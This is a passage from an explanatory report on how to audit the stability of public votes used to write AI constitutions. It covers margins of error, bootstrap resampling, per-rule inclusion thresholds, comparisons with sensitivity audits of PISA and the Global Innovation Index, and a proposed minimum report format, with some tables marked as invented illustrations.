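| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% |
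| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. A gap of 22 points means that they would choose the higher-scoring model about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the harmlessness gap as only just statistically significant, and treat the models as equivalent overall. (Their table labels this row "harmfulness", but their discussion treats a higher score as better.)

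The models differed more on social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given information can't answer a question. The model trained on the public's principles had a lower bias score on all nine dimensions, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The disability result fits the public constitution, which has a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, whereas Anthropic's has none specifically about accessibility.

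It is still uncertain whether the principles caused the reduction. The team trained only one model on each list, so nobody knows how much bias scores would vary between two models trained on the same list with different seeds. The nine results are also not independent, because they all come from the same two models.

The lists therefore differed in about half their concepts, while the models had nearly the same scores for capability and helpfulness. Part of the reason is that those tests have little to do with the principles in dispute. For example, a principle about presenting all sides of an issue does not affect a chatbot's arithmetic. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested four constitutions on ten models and found a related problem in medical ethics. The models already scored highly on acting for the patient's good, and no constitution changed that score much. Scores for respecting patients'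 autonomy and for justice started lower and changed the most. An auditor who tested only whether models acted for the patient's good would have concluded that the choice of constitution hardly mattered.

A large difference in text can also have little effect because many principles are redundant. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduced a constitution from 58 principles to 15, and a model trained on the shorter version still did well on tests of safety, reasoning and mathematics. The Jaccard index of the two versions is only 15/58, or 0.26.

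Small differences in wording can matter, too. "Choose the response that is most reliable" and "Choose the response that is least unreliable" mean the same thing, and human coders would match them. But Kyrychenko and colleagues found that when a model used principles to choose between responses, positive wording led to choices closer to people's preferences than negative wording did.

### When different principles explain the same choices

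Some systems infer principles from people's choices, as OpenAI did in 2025, instead of asking people to vote on statements. An auditor then needs to know whether another model would infer the same principles from the same choices.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which a language model sees pairs of responses with people's preferences and proposes principles that would explain them. The software groups principles with similar embeddings, keeps one from each group, and tests which of those predict the preferences. Opposite principles could have similar embeddings, so the software could group them together and discard one before the test.

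*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the same conversations with two different models. DeepSeek v3.1 inferred principles about relationships and understanding the user's concern, among others. GPT-4o mini inferred more principles about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice. Yet the two models, each using its own principles, predicted people's choices on new examples about equally well, with 65.7 per cent correct for DeepSeek and 66.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

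Because the researchers picked this pair for its close accuracies, it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Two equally accurate sets can also lead to different choices. Each set here was wrong on about 34 per cent of the examples, so the two could disagree on anywhere from almost none of the examples to about 68 per cent, depending on how much their errors overlap. An auditor should therefore compare the choices directly.

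Those choices also depend on how the system combines the principles. Clifford and colleagues also kept the principles fixed and changed the method of combining them. In one version, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, the model applied each principle separately and a majority vote decided the response. The two versions agreed on 73 per cent of examples. After the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles to make them less vague, agreement rose to 78 per cent.

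### Comparing behaviour on prompts that separate the lists

A behavioural comparison works best on prompts where the two lists should lead to different responses. Huang and colleagues did this on a small scale. Two of them read both constitutions and wrote prompts they expected the two models to answer differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's principles declined to answer.

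Zhang and colleagues show how to do this on a large scale. They had language models write more than 410,000 prompts, each forcing a choice between two values, and collected responses from 12 models. For each prompt, another model described a range of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and scored the responses on this scale. The researchers then kept the prompts where the scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5, so at least two models differed by three or more points.

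An auditor could adapt this method without training a model:

1. List the ideas that appear on only one list, which would be 25 from each in the case of 95 ideas with 70 in common.
2. For each idea, write several prompts where following it should change the response. Anthropic's 2023 list discourages medical advice and the public's does not mention it, so one prompt might ask how much ibuprofen to take for a headache.
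3. Add a random sample of ordinary prompts from users.
4. Generate two responses to each prompt. Have a grader model choose between them under each complete list, with the responses in random order, and then make every choice a second time.
5. Report how often the choice changes with the list, and how often it changes when the grader reads the same list again. Give separate figures for the chosen prompts and the ordinary ones.

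Suppose that on prompts the auditor chose to find disagreement, the grader changes its choice 35 per cent of the time when the list changes and 15 per cent of the time when it doesn't. On 1,000 ordinary prompts the figures are 17 and 15 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance. The lists then conflict on some subjects, but this rarely affects everyday use. Reporting only the 35 per cent would exaggerate the difference, while reporting only the 17 per cent would hide a change that could matter a great deal to people who ask about medicine.

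The grader's choices are only a prediction of what a trained model will do. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that positively worded principles worked better for choosing responses, but their trained models followed negatively worded principles well and struggled with positively worded ones. If a developer has the resources to train models, it should train at least two on each list with different seeds, to compare the difference between lists with the difference between seeds.

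### Calculating the noise floor

Part of the noise floor comes from chance in who took part and which statements they saw. An auditor can estimate this part from the stored votes.

The average statement in 2023 had at most about 139 votes. If 70 per cent of those voters agree, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 139) = 0.076

The true level of agreement could therefore be about 8 percentage points higher or lower, even if an auditor changes no design choice. For the same level of agreement, the margin is wider within each opinion group. If the votes divided in proportion to the groups' sizes, a typical statement had about 90 votes from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With 85 per cent agreement in both, the margins are about 7 and 10 points. Together they give the group-aware consensus score a margin of about 0.11, so a statement on the cut-off of 0.723 could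 have a true score from about 0.62 to 0.83. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close enough to the cut-off for chance to decide which side they fell on.

To see what this does to the whole list, the auditor can bootstrap the participants, as with the grid of 144 versions, keeping all of a person's votes together. In each round the auditor regroups the resampled people, recalculates the scores, takes the top 95 ideas and compares them with the published list. After 1,000 rounds, an audit might report this invented result:

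| Compared with the published list | Shared ideas, out of 95 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled participants, average | 80 | 0.73 |
| Resampled participants, lowest 5% of rounds | 74 or fewer | 0.64 or less |
| Second coder's merging | 84 | 0.79 |
| Stricter moderation | 70 | 0.58 |

Using the second coder's merging replaces 11 ideas on the list, fewer than the 15 that resampling participants replaces on average, so who happened to take part probably mattered more than who did the merging. Stricter moderation replaces 25 ideas, more than resampling does in at least 95 per cent of rounds, so the audit should report that the list is sensitive to moderation. Developers would have to decide separately how large a difference to tolerate.

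Both lists in that comparison come from the same votes, so the moderation rule accounts for all 25 replacements, and the auditor should not subtract 15 from them. To check whether the rule's effect depends on who took part, the auditor can apply both moderation rules in every bootstrap round. If the two lists share between 66 and 74 ideas in nearly every round, the effect is stable.

When the altered version has new voters, chance affects both lists, so the auditor should set the baseline by comparing resampled lists with one another instead of with the published list. Resampled lists will usually overlap less with one another than with the published list.

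Bootstrapping also leaves out some variation, because every round uses the same 275 statements, whereas a new group of 1,002 people would have written different ones. It therefore probably understates the noise floor for the whole process, which an auditor can measure only by running the process again with new people. Matching the new statements to the old would add further errors. If coders recognise only 88 of 95 principles in a reworded copy of the same list, they will probably also miss some real matches between lists by different people.

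Comparisons that use a language model need their own baseline. When Clifford and colleagues had the same model apply the same principles twice, it chose the same response 80.5 per cent of the time. Two different models applying the same principles chose the same response 72.2 per cent of the time. An auditor who changed both the principles and the model could therefore see more than a quarter of the choices change, even if the new principles meant the same as the old ones.

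## What standard a result should meet before it informs training

An audit of a public vote on chatbot rules measures, for example, how many ideas two lists share and how often each rule appears. Somebody then has to decide whether the result is stable enough to train a model on. A developer could set a minimum score for the whole list, set one for each rule, publish the figures without any minimum, or rely on a fair procedure instead of a stable result.

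### What developers require in 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a minimum level of stability that public input must reach before it is used in training. That doesn't rule out an unpublished threshold, or one at another company. The 2023 experiment had a numerical cut-off, but it applied to a statement's support in one version of the process, not to whether the statement would have won in other versions.

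OpenAI relies on internal review. For its 2025 exercise, reviewers also considered risks that the data could not show, such as whether a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of authority in the Model Spec, where rules that nobody can override rank above defaults that users can change. It has not quantified this stricter standard for more binding rules.

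OpenAI's researchers have also tested whether one way of summarising public input predicts the preferences of new people. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria for judging answers to particular prompts, which about 1,000 participants rated or wrote. The full dataset has about 15 criteria per prompt, and a shorter version keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The two versions ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90 per cent of the time, so dropping most of the criteria changed few comparisons. But Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, populations or ways of combining ratings would give different criteria.

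Anthropic's current constitution comes from its staff, several Claude models and other contributors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour and that Anthropic treats it as the "final authority" with which all other training should be consistent. More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), and Anthropic also consulted a California judge and a Vatican official. Expert reviewers can spot a bad rule, but their approval is not evidence of what the public would choose from a different set of options.

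### A pass mark for the whole list

A developer could announce before the vote that it will use the list only if no reasonable change to the process replaces more ideas than chance does. In the invented audit of 95 ideas described earlier, resampling the participants left 74 or fewer ideas in common in only 5 per cent of rounds. Stricter moderation left 70 in common, so the list would fail to meet this standard.

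The case for judging the list as a whole is that principles qualify one another. A rule about following instructions means something different when the list also has a rule about protecting other people. A pass mark for the whole list also gives organisers a reason to repair a fragile process, because they cannot just drop the rules that cause trouble.

The standard has to be achievable. If the developer required 90 per cent overlap, or 86 of the 95 ideas, this process could hardly pass, since resampling alone left an average of only 80. The organisers would first have to collect more votes.

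Even a realistic pass mark makes the developer discard the 70 ideas that survived stricter moderation along with the 25 that did not. It also treats all ideas as equally important, so two lists could share 94 of 95 ideas and differ only on whether the model should report users to the police, and the result would pass easily.

### A minimum for each principle

A developer can keep the stable ideas by setting a minimum inclusion frequency for each one. The table uses the earlier grid of 144 versions and adds some invented rules. With a minimum of 90 per cent, a rule has to appear in at least 130 versions.

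| Rule | Versions | Inclusion frequency | Minimum of 80% | Minimum of 90% | Minimum of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect private information | 144 | 100% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Admit uncertainty | 140 | 97% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Answer medical questions directly | 134 | 93% | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Present all sides of political questions | 130 | 90% | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Urge users with serious symptoms to see a doctor | 125 | 87% | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
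| Cite sources | 120 | 83% | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Stay neutral on religion | 72 | 50% | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

As the minimum rises, the constitution shrinks from six rules to four and then to two, and its meaning changes. At 80 per cent, the model should answer medical questions directly and send people with serious symptoms to a doctor. At 90 per cent, the constitution keeps the instruction to answer but loses the safeguard of referral to a doctor, and at 95 per cent it has neither. The developer should therefore decide before the audit which rules belong together, and keep or drop those rules together.

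Nothing in the method singles out 90 per cent. One way to justify a figure is to compare the harm of two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that a rule belongs in the result, A the harm of adopting a rule that does not belong, and B the harm of leaving out one that does. Adopting the rule is better if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which gives:

minimum p = A ÷ (A + B)

A minimum of 90 per cent makes sense if wrongly adopting a rule is nine times as harmful as wrongly leaving it out. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the minimum is 50 per cent. For a rule that protects people, leaving it out may be the worse mistake. The Harvard Gazette reports that Microsoft's code of conduct for AI, published in September 2026, tells a model to let users turn it off. It would be odd to drop such a rule because it appeared in only 85 per cent of versions. This calculation is a rough guide, since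 an inclusion frequency depends on which versions the auditor chose and is not a true probability.

That dependence also makes the minimum easy to manipulate. As shown earlier, replacing three cut-offs with six, most of them nearly identical, raises the sources rule's frequency from 83 to 92 per cent, enough to put it in the constitution. The auditor can guard against this by also reporting a rule's lowest frequency under any single option. For the sources rule this is 50 per cent, at a cut-off of 80 ideas, and adding more cut-offs doesn't change it. But one badly chosen option can then disqualify a good rule, so the auditor has to screen the options first.

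### Disclosure without a pass mark

With any minimum frequency, a small difference can decide whether a rule is kept or dropped. Instead, the developer could publish all the frequencies and explain why it adopted each unstable rule. *Living constitutions* proposes marking provisions as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement is recorded. In an audit, the privacy rule could be marked as settled. A rule that clearly divides the public would be contested, and the sources rule would be underdetermined, because its place depends on technical choices that the votes cannot decide.

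Auditors of policy models already work mainly by disclosure, through a method called sensitivity auditing. Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz explained it in "When All Models Are Wrong" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2014). It extends sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each uncertain input affects a model's output, to the model's purpose, assumptions and framing. They compare it to a tax audit because it comes after the developers have finished and aims to keep them honest, not to improve the model.

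In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) applied the method's seven rules to PISA, a test of 15-year-olds that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses to rank countries. Seventy-nine countries took part in the 2018 round.

| Rule | What the auditor asks | Finding on PISA |
|---|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Do the figures support the claims people make with them? | A document released by the European Commission claimed that higher scores would produce a measurable rise in GDP |
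| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | What does the model take for granted? | One standard can measure useful skills in every country, whatever its curriculum |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Has anyone exaggerated or hidden uncertainty? | The organisers report only the standard error of the scores, although in past rounds some countries left out more than 5 per cent of potential participants |
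| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the developers test the weak points before critics did? | Calls to test how far the rankings depend on the method went unanswered |
| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders repeat the analysis? | Missing data prevent many such tests |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Is this the right question, and whose concerns does it omit? | The test treats education as a means to economic growth |
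| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | What happens when all the uncertain choices vary together? | The published results do not show how far a country's rank could move |

As an example of better reporting, Lo Piano and colleagues offer a statement that a country's rank could vary between five and twenty.

An audit of a menu is much narrower. It mainly follows the fourth and seventh rules, by changing the options and measuring the effect. An auditor who followed the sixth rule would ask whether a vote on chatbot principles was the right exercise at all. Someone who thinks companies are building AI too fast cannot say so by voting on how a chatbot should talk, so that view would be missing from the list even if the list were perfectly stable.

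Saltelli and Funtowicz say people should be suspicious of any model-based conclusion that enters policy without a sound sensitivity analysis, and that its supporters must explain why they did without one. They set no numerical standard. An AI developer could accept the same burden of proof when it uses public input in training.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits composite indicators, which combine many measurements into one ranking. Its *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) tested a ranking of 139 economies on 78 indicators by running 5,000 simulations. Each simulation used a random combination of weights for the index's seven main parts, a treatment of missing data and a method of averaging. For each economy, the audit reported a range covering 90 per cent of its simulated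 ranks.

The range was narrower than 10 places for 85 economies but wider than 20 for seven. Brunei Darussalam, ranked 88th, had a range of 33 places. The auditors advised readers to interpret the ranks cautiously, but they did not ask for these seven economies to be removed, and they judged the ranking as a whole to be reliable. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC Statistical Audit of the 2025 Network Readiness Index* (2026) also gives its overall verdict in words, calling that index "a reliable tool".

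The JRC's work includes a useful threshold for the data, though not for the stability of the result. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. On the JRC's advice, the index then admitted only economies with at least 66 per cent of the data for each half of the index, and Lagüera González and colleagues credit this rule with the improvement. The organisers of a public vote could similarly require a minimum number of votes from each opinion group before they rank a statement. For example, raising a group's votes on a statement from 49 to 200 would halve the 10-point margin of error calculated earlier.

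The simulations kept the list of 78 indicators fixed, so they could not test the effect of changing it. An audit that only recomputes stored votes has the same limitation. The auditors examined the list separately and found that an indicator of how young a country's population is had a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index and tended to favour African countries. They recommended treating it as context instead of a core part of the index. The JRC works at the request of an index's developers, who used some of its suggestions in the final 2025 ranking. This probably improved the index, but it meant the auditors were partly judging their own advice.

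Disclosure suits a ranking better than a constitution, because readers can treat 88th place as a rough figure, but a developer has to decide whether to train on a rule. As a compromise, the developer could draw principles during training in proportion to their inclusion frequencies. The seven frequencies in the table add up to 600, so the privacy rule would make up 17 per cent of the draws and the religion rule 8 per cent. This would avoid a sharp cut-off, but the model might follow the religion rule unpredictably instead of half as strongly as the privacy rule.

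### Relying on a fair procedure

Some people would reject the demand that a result stay the same when the options change. Nobody annuls an election because different candidates would have produced a different winner. No reasonable way of ranking options is completely independent of which options are included, so people need another reason to accept a result that could have been different. They have one if everyone had a fair chance to add options, impartial people applied rules known in advance, and the losers can try again.

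In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a randomly selected council of 100 Americans that would choose three AI constitutions every two years. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, a few research organisations, and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures.

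Two fair councils could still disagree. If 55 per cent of the public prefer one constitution to another, a random council of 100 would favour the less popular one about 13 per cent of the time and split evenly about 5 per cent. A defender of the procedure can accept these outcomes because everyone had the same chance of a seat.

The council's limited control over its options is harder to accept. It would choose among submitted constitutions rather than draft its own, and AI companies could enter theirs without collecting signatures. A government body would analyse the submissions and probably help to compile and vet the council's training materials. Even a fair final vote could not select a popular option that never entered the pool.

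Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. That would reduce the developers' influence, but somebody would still have to set the assembly's agenda. *Living constitutions* reports a simulation in which its proposed process remained robust when half the citizens acted in bad faith. The simulation assumed that 75 per cent of the deliberative body had good intentions, so it cannot show that a real selection method would produce such a body.

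An audit can help check whether a procedure was as fair as it looked. If replacing one moderator changes a fifth of the rules, that moderator had too much power, even if they followed the instructions carefully.

### Bland rules and missing ones

A standard that rewards stability may favour rules too vague for anyone to reject. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It adds that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might get different levels of agreement, even though it describes them as logically equivalent.

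Suppose people split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should store conversations, but nearly all of them agree that "The AI should handle personal information responsibly." The vague rule will win in every set of options, and neither a rule for storing conversations nor a rule against it will pass a consensus cut-off. The vague rule will then appear perfectly stable in the audit, even though it leaves the developer to decide whether to store conversations.

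Some popular rules are empty, but others, such as the 2023 principle against endorsing torture, are not. The auditor needs a separate test to tell them apart, and OpenAI's drafting advice provides one. OpenAI wants rules clear enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether it complies. It also says the Model Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". An auditor could give two supporters of a rule the same ten prompts and answers. If they often disagree about which answers comply, the organisers should rewrite the rule and hold another vote.

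Another objection is that every menu in the audit may lack the same important option. Saltelli and Funtowicz describe a flood-planning case in which experts modelled river flow and the costs and benefits of flood defences for years without considering whether to store water upstream. One reason was software that filled in hollows in the landscape so that all the water flowed downhill. The experts considered upstream storage only after local people joined the project. Rerunning the old models with different settings would not have suggested it.

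For a public vote, the best protection is to ask new people the open question suggested earlier. If none of 300 randomly chosen people raises an idea, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the public would raise it unprompted. Many more might support the idea if someone else suggested it, so the auditor should also ask outside critics what is missing. The auditor should then publish a list of subjects that no menu covered.

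### Who controls the audit

Choosing the menus for an audit is also a way of controlling the agenda, and it is much easier to block a rule than to add one. If a rule must appear in at least 90 per cent of 144 versions, 15 versions designed to exclude it are enough to remove it, even if it appears in all the others. Adding a rule that would otherwise lose everywhere takes 130 versions designed to include it.

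A strict minimum may be reasonable if nothing replaces the blocked rule. But if the developer substitutes its own unaudited rule, the minimum increases the developer's power over the result. To prevent this, the developer could audit its own rule in the same way or let participants vote on a replacement.

People can also game a threshold. Saltelli and Funtowicz quote the economist Joseph Stiglitz on how bankers used the financial models behind the 2008 crisis partly to maximise the share of poor mortgages that could get a top credit rating. Registering the versions before the vote stops organisers from leaving out those in which their favourite rule fails, but they could still make the rule vaguer to reach 90 per cent, which is another reason to test whether the rules are clear.

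An outside auditor also helps, as long as the developer cannot block publication or replace the auditor after a bad result. Other outsiders need access to the data too. US government guidelines require agencies to make models behind regulatory decisions available to third parties, who can then change the inputs and see whether the conclusions change. Saltelli and Funtowicz concede that opponents of a regulation could use such audits to obstruct it, but they think open development is a better defence than secrecy.

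*Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) points out that both sides in a dispute can use a sensitivity audit. Each side then has to engage with the other's evidence instead of dismissing it. For a vote on chatbot rules, the developer could publish the votes, the rejected statements and the code, so that critics can compute their own grids and compare them with the developer's.

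### What participants' time is worth

Repeated votes also take more participant time. The design with seven separate votes described earlier needs 7,000 people. If each person spends 20 minutes, the audit takes about 2,300 hours, compared with about 330 for a single vote of 1,000 people. Participants may object to spending that time on paraphrases and test statements the developer never intended to use.

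Auditors should therefore begin with data people have already provided. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reused opinions from a 2023 UK experiment in which a language model wrote consensus statements for small groups. Each of its 301 prompts contained a policy question and three to six people's opinions. The researchers produced 20 variants of each prompt, 6,020 in total, to study vulnerability and robustness without collecting new opinions.

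New votes are worth collecting when stored data cannot answer the question and the answer could change what the developer does. The organisers should tell participants that some of their votes are for testing, and pay them for the extra time.

### Stricter standards for more binding uses

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on what it will do with the result. A user can change a default about tone but not a hard rule. A developer can also correct a rule more easily in a model it runs itself than in one people have already downloaded. The following scale is a suggestion, not current practice.

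| Use of the result | Evidence the developer should have |
|---|---|
| Ideas for staff who write the rules | The votes and a list of decision points |
| Defaults that users can change | Inclusion frequencies from stored votes |
| Rules that users cannot change | The same, plus votes on an independently written menu, a clarity test and an outside auditor |
| Training a model that anyone can download | The same, plus a repeat of the whole process with new participants |

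A developer can ask for more evidence about a rule without requiring a higher inclusion frequency. A rule that protects people from serious harm may deserve a thorough audit and still belong on the list with an inclusion frequency of 60 per cent, if leaving it out would be a worse mistake than including it. A single minimum for all rules would hide that judgement. The developer should publish the frequencies for every use, base any minimum on the harm each kind of mistake would cause, and treat a large change in the whole list as a reason to investigate before training.

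### A minimum report

No standard format exists for reporting how stable a public input process is. As a proposal, the organisers could publish at least the following:

1. **Purpose:** how the developer will use the result, whether users can override the rules, and when the developer will review them.
2. **Menu:** who wrote each statement, which ones the moderators rejected or reworded and why, and which subjects no menu covered.
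3. **Votes:** the number of votes on each statement from each opinion group, and any minimum the organisers applied.
4. **Plan:** the decision points and options that the auditor registered before the vote, with reasons for any later changes.
5. **Whole list:** how many ideas each change to the process replaced, next to the number that chance alone replaced.
6. **Each rule:** its support, its inclusion frequency, its lowest frequency under any single option, and what makes it drop out. Rules that narrowly missed the list need the same figures.
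7. **Decision:** which rules the developer adopted, changed or rejected, and whether it audited the rules it added itself.
8. **Auditor:** who did the audit, who paid for it, what data they could see, and how outsiders can repeat it.

A short entry for the invented sources rule might read: "The rule 'Cite sources' is supported by 86 per cent of voters. It appears in 120 of 144 versions (83 per cent), and in half the versions with a cut-off of 80 ideas. It drops out when the cut-off is 80 and the software forms four or five groups. It was adopted as a default that users can turn off, because a mistake would be easy to correct."
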